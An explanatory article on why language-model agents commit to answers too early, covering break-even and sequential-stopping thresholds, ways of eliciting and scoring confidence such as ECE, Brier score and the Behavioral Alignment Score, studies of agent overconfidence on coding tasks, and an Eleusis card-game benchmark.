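# Premature guessing by language-model agents told to guess only when confident

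## What is a premature guess, and how sure should an agent be before it guesses?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns, choosing an action, getting the result and choosing again. An action may be a web search, a line of code, a question to the user or a final answer. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and can allow or block its actions. An agent commits when it gives a final answer or takes an action that ends or limits further evidence-gathering. Premature guessing is committing too soon. Many agents do this even when told to guess only when confident, and the confidence they report often exceeds their accuracy. The opposite fault is to keep gathering evidence when it is no longer worth the effort, and fixing one fault can cause the other.

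How sure an agent should be before it guesses depends on the reward for a right answer, the penalty for a wrong one, the effort needed to gather more evidence, and whether that evidence could change the agent's choice.

### The choice at each turn

In twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it, choosing each turn between naming a candidate and asking another yes-or-no question. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2024) used the game to test language models in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*. One model, the judge, is given the secret and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe"; the model under test has twenty turns to find it. Good players opened with questions that cut the remaining candidates roughly in half, and went through single candidates only late in the game. Weaker models often went through possibilities one at a time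 before broad questions had narrowed the field, which the paper calls early enumeration. In one game the secret was a printer. After the judge confirmed that it was a tool or device, the guesser asked in turn whether people used it for communication, transport, construction, entertainment, cooking, cleaning, protection and sport, and the judge answered no each time.

Early enumeration is a planning fault related to the premature guess. It differs because a wrong name in this version of the game uses one turn, the same as any other question. "Is it a tiger?" is then just a weak question that removes a single candidate. When to guess becomes a separate problem if a wrong guess carries its own penalty, or if someone has asked the player to hold back.

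An early example of such a request appears in *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024), a collection of nearly 100 tests drawn from Carlini's own conversations with language models. One test is a game of twenty questions about an animal, with the instruction: "Do not make your final guess until you are absolutely sure." In one recorded game, the animal was a llama. The first eleven answers established that it was a furry farm animal with hooves and no horns, that it gives milk, and that people do not commonly raise it for meat. The model wrote that it was quite confident and asked whether the animal was a cow, which was wrong. With eight questions left, it apologised for its "hasty conclusion", asked about the animal's neck and its spitting, and named the llama at question seventeen.

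Outside the game, an agent has more ways to abstain, which means declining to commit. It can say that it does not know, ask the user, hand the task to a person or another system, or gather more evidence. Saying "I don't know" may end the task without a result, while running another search keeps the task open but uses more resources. *CaRT* (2025), a paper on training models to stop at the right time, reduces the choice at each step to two actions, continue and terminate. It counts a model's further reasoning as information-seeking, along with questions to someone else, so an agent can also stop thinking too early. A stopping rule determines, from the evidence so far, when to stop gathering and commit, and every agent in effect follows one, even if nobody wrote it down.

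### Finding the answer, judging it, and acting on the judgement

An agent may guess at a bad moment for any of three reasons. It may be unable to find the answer. It may find a plausible answer but misjudge how likely that answer is to be right. Or it may judge the likelihood correctly but still guess at the wrong time.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) make the same distinctions in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They gave multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024 and told them the score for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Two of the outputs they print show how a model can go from the same judgement to different actions. Both put the chance of being right at 0.95, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one. The first output calculates that answering is worth 0.55 of a point on average (0.95 minus 0.40) and concludes that the model should answer. The second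 notes, without calculating the average, that a wrong answer is heavily penalised and concludes that the potential loss outweighs the gain. The first conclusion is right, because at that confidence the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could reason about payoffs when there was no question to answer. The models could choose one of four boxes or decline, and a right choice earned nothing while a wrong one lost a point. Declining was clearly the best option, and the models declined 93 to 99% of the time. When the same scoring applied to graduate-level science questions, they declined only 6 to 42% of the time. So the models could reason about payoffs, but they mostly failed to apply that reasoning when they also had a question to answer.

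Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports, in words or numbers. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated model makes at 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. These three terms concern the agent's judgement of its answer, while a belief-action gap is a mismatch between what a model reports believing and what it then does. For example, a model might report a 40% chance of being right and commit to its answer anyway, under rules where guessing at 40% loses on average. An agent can be well calibrated and have a large belief-action gap, or be poorly calibrated and have a small one.

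### Why a right guess can be premature

A guess is premature if waiting had a higher expected value than guessing, given the evidence available at the time. Expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Whether the guess turns out to be right doesn't affect whether it was premature.

Suppose that four equally likely animals still fit every answer in a game of twenty questions, and plenty of questions remain. A player who names one of them will be right a quarter of the time. If a wrong guess is penalized much more than another question, the guess is premature even if it turns out to be right. A player who is 97% sure, and has no question left that would help enough to justify asking it, does not guess prematurely, though three in a hundred such guesses will be wrong. The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of premature guessing, because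 it mixes bad timing with bad luck and inability. Counting premature guesses also requires knowing what the evidence supported when the agent guessed and what the agent would have had to give up to learn more.

Whether an agent should wait before guessing also depends on the source of its uncertainty. In the llama game, the answer is fixed from the start, so all of the player's uncertainty is missing information, which questions can supply. But an agent that must predict tomorrow's throw of a die tonight will be right one time in six at best, however much it searches. Philosophers and statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatory. An agent can report the same confidence with either kind. If it is 70% sure of a llama and can ask a question that would settle the matter, it should probably ask. If it is 70% sure of rain tomorrow and has already read the best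 forecast, it has nothing more to gather tonight and must commit or decline at that confidence, though waiting has value again if the task allows it to answer in the morning. To decide whether to wait, an agent therefore needs some idea of what the next observation could change, as well as a confidence figure.

Gathering more of the available information may not change an agent's guess. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a paper on building training environments for agents, describes a case in which a model spends points to inspect up to 14 candidates and then picks one. Both before and after training, the model found the eventual winner, worth 93.29 points, within the first few inspections. The untrained model inspected all 14, spent 134 points and finished at −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, spent 27 and finished at 66.29. The six extra inspections used 107 points and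 led to the same pick. The trained model could not be certain when it stopped that its leading candidate would stay ahead, so the case for stopping rested on its judgement that a dramatically better candidate was unlikely to be among those left.

### The break-even threshold

Take the simplest case first, in which the agent can only guess or abstain for good. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If the agent has probability p of being right, a guess is worth on average

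p − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold, the probability of being right at which guessing has the same expected value as abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this form for a test that varies the penalty to see whether models abstain more. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the threshold is 50%. At a penalty of 4 it is 80%, at 9 it is 90%, and at 99 it is 99%. If a right answer earns G points instead of 1, the threshold is L/(G + L).

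The value of a guess also equals (1 + L) × (p − threshold). A guess just under the threshold therefore loses little on average, but the same shortfall loses more as the penalty grows. If p is ten percentage points below the threshold, the average loss is 0.2 points when L is 1 and a full point when L is 9.

So far abstaining has carried no penalty, but it often has drawbacks. Handing a task over takes up a person's time, and a patient whom nobody diagnoses goes untreated. If abstaining loses A points, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong guess and 1 point for abstaining, an agent should guess when it is at least 80% confident, rather than 90%.

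An instruction to guess "only when confident" omits the gain and loss that the formula requires. In one scoring scheme that Wu and colleagues used, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so break-even was 89%. In another, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so break-even was 11%. The questions had four options, so under the second scheme even a blind guess, with a 25% chance of being right, was worth making. A model that is 60% sure should decline under the first scheme and answer under the second. If the instruction doesn't include the gain and loss, the agent has to choose the threshold itself. A person who writes "only when confident" with a pub quiz in mind may mean 60%, while one thinking of a drug dose may mean 99%.

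The stricter-sounding "absolutely sure" doesn't set a usable threshold either. Read literally, it means 100%, but L/(1 + L) is below 100% for any finite penalty. A player with any doubt, as every player of the animal game would have, could never name an animal. A model that does name one has applied some lower threshold, which the prompt doesn't specify. Designers can avoid this by including the scores in the prompt. In the card game Eleusis, as Hugging Face adapted it for language models, a wrong guess loses two points and each turn of delay loses one, so the threshold for a well-calibrated player is two thirds.

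### Why an agent should often wait beyond break-even

Break-even is the confidence at which guessing is as good as giving up. An agent that works over several turns can also look once more before deciding, so it needs more confidence than break-even to justify guessing now.

Statisticians worked this out in the 1940s, with quality control in factories as an early use. The usual hypothesis test fixed the number of observations in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, instead let the number depend on the observations themselves. After each one, the tester accepts the first hypothesis, accepts the second, or takes another observation. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. This ratio is how many times more probable the observations so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The limits depend on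 the error rates the tester will tolerate, and are 9 and 1/9 for a 10% chance of error in either direction.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, then proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. That theorem takes the error rates as given. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead started from penalties for taking the wrong action and for sampling, and asked which rule is best overall. They gave explicit solutions for two actions and a sampling penalty proportional to the number of observations.

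In a small example of that form, two hypotheses start out equally likely, and each observation points to the true one with probability 0.75. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and each observation deducts 1. A guess breaks even at a confidence of 20/30, or 67%.

Each observation for a hypothesis multiplies its odds by three (0.75 divided by 0.25), and each observation against it divides them by three. Opposite observations cancel, so the odds depend only on the lead, which is how many more observations favour one side than the other. A lead of one gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A lead of two gives 9 to 1, or 90%, which is Wald's limit for a 10% error rate. A lead of three gives 27 to 1, or 96%.

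An agent that stops at a lead of one always stops after its first observation. Its confidence is then 75%, which is above break-even, and its guess is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 points on average. Subtracting 1 point for the observation leaves 1.5. An agent that waits for a lead of two makes a better guess, worth 7 points, but needs more observations. Each observation moves the lead towards the truth by half a step on average, since three in four go the right way and one in four the wrong way. The final lead is two steps in the right direction nine times in ten and two steps in the wrong direction once in ten, which averages 1.6 steps in the right direction. The agent therefore needs 1.6 / 0.5 = 3.2 observations on average, which leaves 7 − 3.2 = 3.8 points. The same calculation for longer leads gives the rest of the table.

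| Commit at a lead of | Chance of being right | Average number of observations | Value of the guess | Value after paying for observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 96% | 5.6 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 99% | 7.8 | 9.6 | 1.8 |

The best rule is to wait for 90% confidence before guessing, although guessing breaks even at 67%. An agent that commits at 75% makes a premature guess every time, and three quarters of those guesses are right. An agent that follows the best rule is never premature and is wrong one time in ten. Waiting for 96% earns slightly less than the best rule, and waiting for 99% earns half as much. The agent also benefits from using the evidence to decide when to stop. If it had to fix the number of observations beforehand and go with the majority, its best choice would be three, which would make it right 84% of the time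 and earn 2.3 points.

Another observation does not, on average, make an agent surer. At a lead of one, the agent is 75% sure. The next observation agrees with the first with probability 0.625, which raises the agent's belief to 90%, and disagrees with probability 0.375, which lowers it to 50%. The weighted average is 75%, the same as before. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about agents that can pay to pass a task up to another agent. The belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Waiting can still improve the decision, much as an option on a share has value even when nobody expects the share price to rise.

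Waiting helps because the agent can act differently depending on what it observes next. If the next observation agrees, the agent guesses, and the guess is worth 7 points. If it disagrees, the agent is back at the start, where it does not guess and playing on is worth 3.8. Weighting these values by their probabilities and subtracting 1 for the observation gives 4.8, which is 2.3 more than the 2.5 for guessing at once. At a lead of two, one more observation followed by the best play is worth about 6.7, while guessing is worth 7, so the agent should stop observing and guess.

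Written as a general rule, the value of holding a belief p is the largest of three amounts:

V(p) = max { value of guessing now, value of abstaining, −c + average of V(p′) }

where c is the price of an observation and p′ is the belief after it. V appears on both sides because the agent faces the same choice again next turn. Working backwards from the last possible turn solves the equation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* states the optimal policy for its agents in this form, with costs in place of gains, and contrasts it with a myopic rule that ignores the value of being able to continue. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), on agents that acquire tools one after another, likewise compares the payoff from stopping with the best payoff from any later stopping point, and not just the next one.

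Looking only one step ahead can make an agent give up too early. If the penalty in the example rises from 20 to 40, break-even becomes 80%. One observation then leaves the agent at 75%, too unsure to guess, so making only one observation wastes a point. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore gives up at the start and earns nothing, while one that holds out for a lead of three earns 2.6 points on average.

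How long an agent should wait before guessing depends as much on the points deducted for each observation as on the penalty for a wrong guess. With a penalty of 20, a guess breaks even at 67% confidence, whatever the deduction. If each observation deducts half a point, the agent should wait for a lead of three, or 96% confidence. If each deducts 3 points, no observation is worth making, and the agent should decline to guess at the outset.

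The two thresholds differ widely in a game from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026). One of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or first verify one, and each verification multiplies the eventual reward by a factor γ below 1. A wrong commitment carries no penalty beyond the missed prize, so break-even is zero and any guess beats giving up, but the agent should often verify first. With two boxes, one verification reveals where the prize is, so verifying first earns a fraction γ of the prize. Committing at once earns an expected fraction p, the probability that the chosen box is right, so the agent should commit only when p exceeds γ. If verification reduces the reward only slightly, say γ = 0.95, the agent should wait unless it is more than 95% sure.

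Ding and colleagues give the same cut-off for any number of boxes. With more than two, it can be too strict because one look may not identify the right box. If the chances are 50, 25 and 25% and γ is 0.55, the agent should verify first according to the cut-off, but committing at once is worth 0.50 and verifying first is worth at most 0.43. Their version for factual questions allows for imperfect evidence. The agent should look a fact up when γ times its chance of being right after the lookup is at least its chance of being right without it. If a lookup would make it right 80% of the time and γ is 0.9, it should answer from memory only when its chance of being right is above 72%.

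All of these rules assume the agent's probabilities are correct. In the two-hypothesis example, the best instruction is to commit at 90% and not before. But an agent that believes each observation is 90% reliable, when the true figure is 75%, will calculate that it is 90% sure after the first observation, and commit. It follows the instruction exactly, yet it is right 75% of the time and earns 1.5 points instead of 3.8, the same as an agent that ignores the instruction and guesses at its first opportunity. If told to wait for 95%, this agent would wait for a lead of two, report 99% and earn the full 3.8. But to choose that number, whoever writes the instruction has to know how far the agent's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

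## How is an agent's confidence elicited and scored while it works?

To measure how far an agent's confidence exceeds its accuracy, an experimenter needs a confidence score at the points where the agent could commit to an answer, and a record of whether its answer at those points was right. Several methods can produce this score, but they don't all measure the same thing, and some change how the agent behaves.

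### Asking for a number

The simplest method is for the harness to require the model, at every turn, to write down its best answer so far and the probability that it is right, as Hugging Face's version of Eleusis does. The probability can be scored only if there is an answer to check. This method also records the agent's confidence on turns when it does not submit a guess. But the model reads its own earlier output on every later turn, so once it has written "llama, 70%", it may stick to the guess or to the number. Having to state a probability may also make the agent more careful.

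The harness can ask about confidence without affecting the original run by copying the conversation, putting the question to the copy, recording the reply and deleting the copy. Researchers have used such copies to follow agents whose search tools were failing. However, the question makes the copy assess its chances, while the agent in the original run may choose its next action without doing so. If the copy reports 40% confidence and the agent commits to an answer anyway, the agent may have disregarded a low estimate or may never have made one.

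The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects how overconfident it appears. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of asking five models for their confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the prompt asked for one answer and its probability, all five were clearly overconfident. When it asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers took the most probable, every model made fewer highly confident errors, though accuracy hardly changed. A likely reason is that listing rival answers makes it harder to put nearly all the probability on one.

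### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B, so the model doesn't have to be asked how confident it is. However, these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. When the answer is free text, the model also divides its probability among different wordings, such as "llama" and "a llama", so a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the answer.

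A model that reasons before answering has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the answer's token probability is close to 1 whether or not it is right. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found this pattern in models running in thinking mode. Token probability is even less informative for agents, because the final action may just be a command to submit the work, and the probability of that command need not reflect a mistake made twenty steps earlier.

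Repeated sampling needs only the model's text. The experimenter asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence score. This measures consistency, which can differ a lot from accuracy. If the conversation contains a misleading search result, all ten samples may repeat the same mistake. Running the whole task ten times would also test whether the agent finds the same evidence each time. However, this takes ten times the computing, and an agent that sends emails or changes a database may do harm by repeating its work. Researchers have compared some of these signals as stopping rules in a quiz game.

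*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to need neither token probabilities nor repeated runs. A model reads the record of one finished run and splits the claim that the task succeeded into smaller claims. For a software repair, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that the change caused no new ones. The model collects evidence for and against each claim and gives each a probability, and the method multiplies these probabilities to get an overall confidence. Five claims at 90% each give 59%. The multiplication assumes that the claims are independent once the record is known. If they still tend to be true or false together, the product is too low. On three sets of agent tasks, this method was better calibrated than asking for one overall number or sampling ten true-or-false verdicts.

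### Turning confidence into a score

A reliability diagram is a graph of calibration. It groups guesses into bins by stated confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the guesses:

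ECE = Σ (guesses in bin / all guesses) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The Brier score is the average of (s − z)² over individual guesses, where s is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and an agent that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

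Utility is the number of points an agent earns under a stated reward and penalty if it guesses whenever its confidence is above the break-even threshold.

Suppose an agent has ten answers, reports 80% confidence in each, and is right about two. Each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so its Brier score is (2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64)/10 = 0.52. If it had reported 20%, the score would have been (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04)/10 = 0.16. If a right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, guessing breaks even at 67% confidence. At 80% confidence the agent therefore makes all ten guesses and earns 2 − 16 = −14 points, while at 20% it abstains and earns 0. The table adds an agent that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

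| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −14 |
| 20% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% for the two right, 10% for the eight wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2 |

The agent that reports 20% for everything scores better on ECE, although its reports cannot identify which answers are worth giving. Any agent can reach a low ECE by reporting its average success rate every time. King and colleagues found a similar fault when they had a second model compute the probability of the agent's final action, as a substitute for token probabilities that might not be available from the agent's own model. The resulting probabilities looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures hardly better than chance.

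### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Utility under a single penalty can also hide poor calibration. If the penalty in the example were 9 points, the break-even confidence threshold would be 90%, and the agent that reports 80% would abstain and earn 0, as would the calibrated agent. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues therefore proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages utility over all thresholds.

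For each threshold t between 0 and 1, a right guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. This penalty makes t the break-even threshold. The score assumes that the agent guesses whenever its stated confidence s is at least t, and it gives every threshold equal weight. A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold up to s, which averages to s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of the same thresholds, and adding up those losses with an integral gives

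s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer therefore scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −0.81 at 80% and −3.6 at 99%. At 100% the loss would be infinite, so the paper caps confidence at 99.99%. The three agents in the table have BAS values of −0.49, 0.02 and 0.18.

An agent can't improve its expected BAS by misreporting its confidence. If it reports confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. This makes BAS a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score and log loss. Log loss is −ln(s) for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

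Log loss penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally. Reporting 1% confidence in a right answer adds 4.6 to the loss, and so does reporting 99% confidence in a wrong one. Under BAS, the right answer at 1% still earns 0.01, so the agent gives up less than a point, while the wrong answer at 99% loses 3.6. BAS treats the two errors differently because it scores what the agent would do at each confidence level. Too little confidence makes the agent abstain and miss a reward, but too much makes it guess even when the penalty is very large. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues still found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated across models and tasks, because the models were much more often overconfident than underconfident.

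Models with similar ECE can have very different BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%, but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. All twelve models in the main comparison had a negative BAS on these questions, which is worse than the 0 a program would score by giving every answer 0% confidence.

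BAS treats abstaining as final and worth nothing, so its thresholds are the confidence levels at which answering is worth the same as abstaining. An agent that can gather more evidence should often wait for higher confidence than that. A high BAS means that the agent's confidence would support good decisions about whether to answer, but it doesn't measure whether the agent stopped searching at the right time.

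### Forecasts before, during and after a task

When the task is to repair a program, the agent may have no short answer to attach a probability to, so researchers ask it for the chance that the whole task will succeed. A forecast made before the task could help decide whether to start, one made during it whether to continue, and one made afterwards whether to submit the work. A reasoning model asked for a forecast before a short task may solve the task in its hidden reasoning before it gives the forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, prevented this by switching off hidden reasoning for single-step coding tasks.

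Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts before, during and after 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made each forecast. Before the task, this second agent could read the code but not run it. During the task, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed change. The study therefore measures how a model judges work by a copy of itself, which may differ from the confidence of the agent doing the work.

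| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | At 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's agents succeeded 22% of the time, but the success rate predicted in the reviews afterwards was 77%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%.

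The average forecasts fell during the work, but those for runs that went on to succeed stayed within five percentage points of those for runs that went on to fail. Claude's average fell from 64% before the task to 17% at the three-quarter mark, much closer to its actual success rate of 27%. Even so, a rule that stopped runs with low forecasts would have stopped successful and failing runs about equally often.

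Forecasts made before the task separated successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the reviewers had more information. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these estimates are imprecise, and none of the three differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not know the exact name of a setting in the browser engine. After seeing the proposed change, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

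The researchers also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving a forecast. This lowered ECE for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the search for bugs had mostly lowered all its forecasts about equally. A statistical correction to GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE much further, to 0.01. This kind of correction rescales the forecasts without changing their order, so it can't help anyone tell a good change from a bad one. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the search did find something, though these differences were not statistically significant either.

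In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast after every tool call (a request from the agent to run a command or use a program). Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, with up to 70 calls per task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues saw average forecasts fall during the work instead. They took forecasts from a separate agent told to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the trend.

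Overconfidence before a task also appears in more recent models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier of two sets, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, and these two gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

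### Confidence inferred from a choice

An experimenter can also infer confidence from what a model does. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. The model first sees the teammate's results on earlier questions. A model with accurate confidence should answer the questions it would get right and delegate the others. Ackerman had already tested each model on every question separately, so he could also check whether it had correctly answered the ones it later delegated.

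The models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, showed some of this ability. Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer and its correctness in the earlier test, controlling for surface features such as the question's topic and length. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge, and 0 would mean none. Many models scored significantly above zero, but the highest value across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than its stronger player would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

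This result partly reflects the measure used, because a model may be unsure and still get a question right. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with token probabilities where these were available. The choices correlated with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options, at up to nearly 0.5. The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

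Whether a model answers or delegates depends on its confidence and on how much confidence it requires before answering. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too seldom. The same pattern appeared when there was no teammate and the models could pass instead, so a poor estimate of the teammate's skill doesn't explain it. A model that delegates too often may distinguish hard questions from easy ones quite well but still require too much confidence before answering.

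Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before each decision to accept or decline, the model gave its probability of success. The tasks were selected so that the model could solve half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. But its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Most of the change was in how much risk it accepted, although its choices alone would suggest that it had become much less confident.

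### Scoring an agent that chooses when to stop

Most of these measures come from tests in which each question stands alone, but the turns of one run depend on each other. Suppose an agent wrongly settles on "cow" at turn 4 and reports 90% confidence in it for the next fifteen turns. Pooling all turns counts this one mistake many times and gives long runs more weight than short ones. It also overstates the precision of the results, because fifteen turns from one run provide much less independent evidence than fifteen separate runs. An experimenter can reduce the problem by averaging within each run first, then calculating the margin of error from the run averages.

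*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) defines expected calibration error at each turn and over all turns together. The per-turn version counts each run once, but if runs end when the agent commits, the late turns contain only unfinished runs, which may be harder than average. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) instead compares conversations by how much information they have revealed. It also checks whether confidence rises because of new information or just because more turns have passed.

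The same paper proposes that confidence should rise consistently as useful information arrives. This makes sense when every turn narrows the possibilities, but not when evidence can conflict. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, a second observation that contradicts the first should reduce the agent's confidence from 75% to 50%.

An agent also selects which confidence reports accompany its final guesses, because it chooses when to commit. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right at every turn, but its reports are noisy and equally likely to be 60% or 80%. If it commits the first time it reports 80%, all its final guesses carry 80% confidence, but only 70% of them are right. Scoring only those guesses makes the agent look overconfident by ten percentage points, even though its reports average 70% over all turns. The score at commitment shows how far a user can trust a final answer,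 while tentative answers at fixed turns show how the agent judges evidence when it doesn't choose when to answer.

The test also needs enough tasks that the agent can solve with the evidence available to it, and the results should include how often it declined those tasks. In the case of ten guesses with two right, declining everything earned 0 points and guessing earned −14, so a test made up of such cases would reward an agent that never commits. Barkan and colleagues offered contracts on which always declining earned nothing, always accepting earned nothing on average, and perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract.

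## What happened when models played a game that punishes early guesses?

Eleusis is a card game that Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery. One player makes up a secret rule about which cards the others may play, and they try to discover it by playing cards and seeing which ones the rule allows. Louapre (2026) adapted the game into a single-player test for language models in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* The test deducts points for delay as well as for wrong guesses, so an agent can't do well by never guessing.

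### How the game works

The model holds 12 cards from two ordinary decks and plays one each turn. A card that obeys the secret rule joins a line of accepted cards, and a card that breaks it goes to one side. A round lasts at most 30 turns. On any turn the model may also guess the rule, and its score for the round is

31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses.

A right guess on turn 8, after one wrong guess, earns 21 points. The round ends early if the score falls to zero, which would happen by turn 11 if a player guessed wrong on every turn.

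Louapre illustrates the game with the rule that colours must alternate. The first accepted cards are the five of spades, the jack of hearts and the jack of spades. These cards fit the right rule, but they also fit "each card must differ in suit from the one before", which is also in the benchmark's list of rules. The player then tries the ten of clubs. The game rejects it, which eliminates the suit rule, because clubs and spades are different suits of the same colour. A player who had named the colour rule one turn earlier would have been right, but only by luck. Playing another spade instead of the ten of clubs would not have distinguished the two rules, because both forbid it.

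Each turn, the prompt gives the model the rules of the game, the accepted and rejected cards, its hand, its wrong guesses so far, and its play and reasoning from the last three turns. The model replies with a summary of its reasoning, a card to play, a tentative rule, its confidence in that rule from 0 to 10 (7 means a 70% chance of being right), and a decision on whether to guess.

Louapre wrote 26 secret rules. Some concern single cards, such as "only red cards", and others depend on the cards already in the line, such as "the suits go hearts, spades, clubs, diamonds and round again". Each model played every rule three times, for 78 rounds per model. The random seed, which sets the hand and deck order, changed each time, but all the models got the same decks. In the first set of results, every model found "only red cards" every time. The hardest rule requires ranks to come in pairs, with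 each pair different from the one before, and the models found it in only 8% of rounds.

To check a guess, a second language model translates it into computer code. A program then plays out 100 random continuations from the current position, each up to 40 turns long, and tests all 52 cards at every turn. The guess counts as right only if it agrees with the secret rule every time. Different wordings of the same rule therefore pass, as do rules that are wrong in general but give the same results from the current position onward. For example, if the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, so the program accepts "only red cards".

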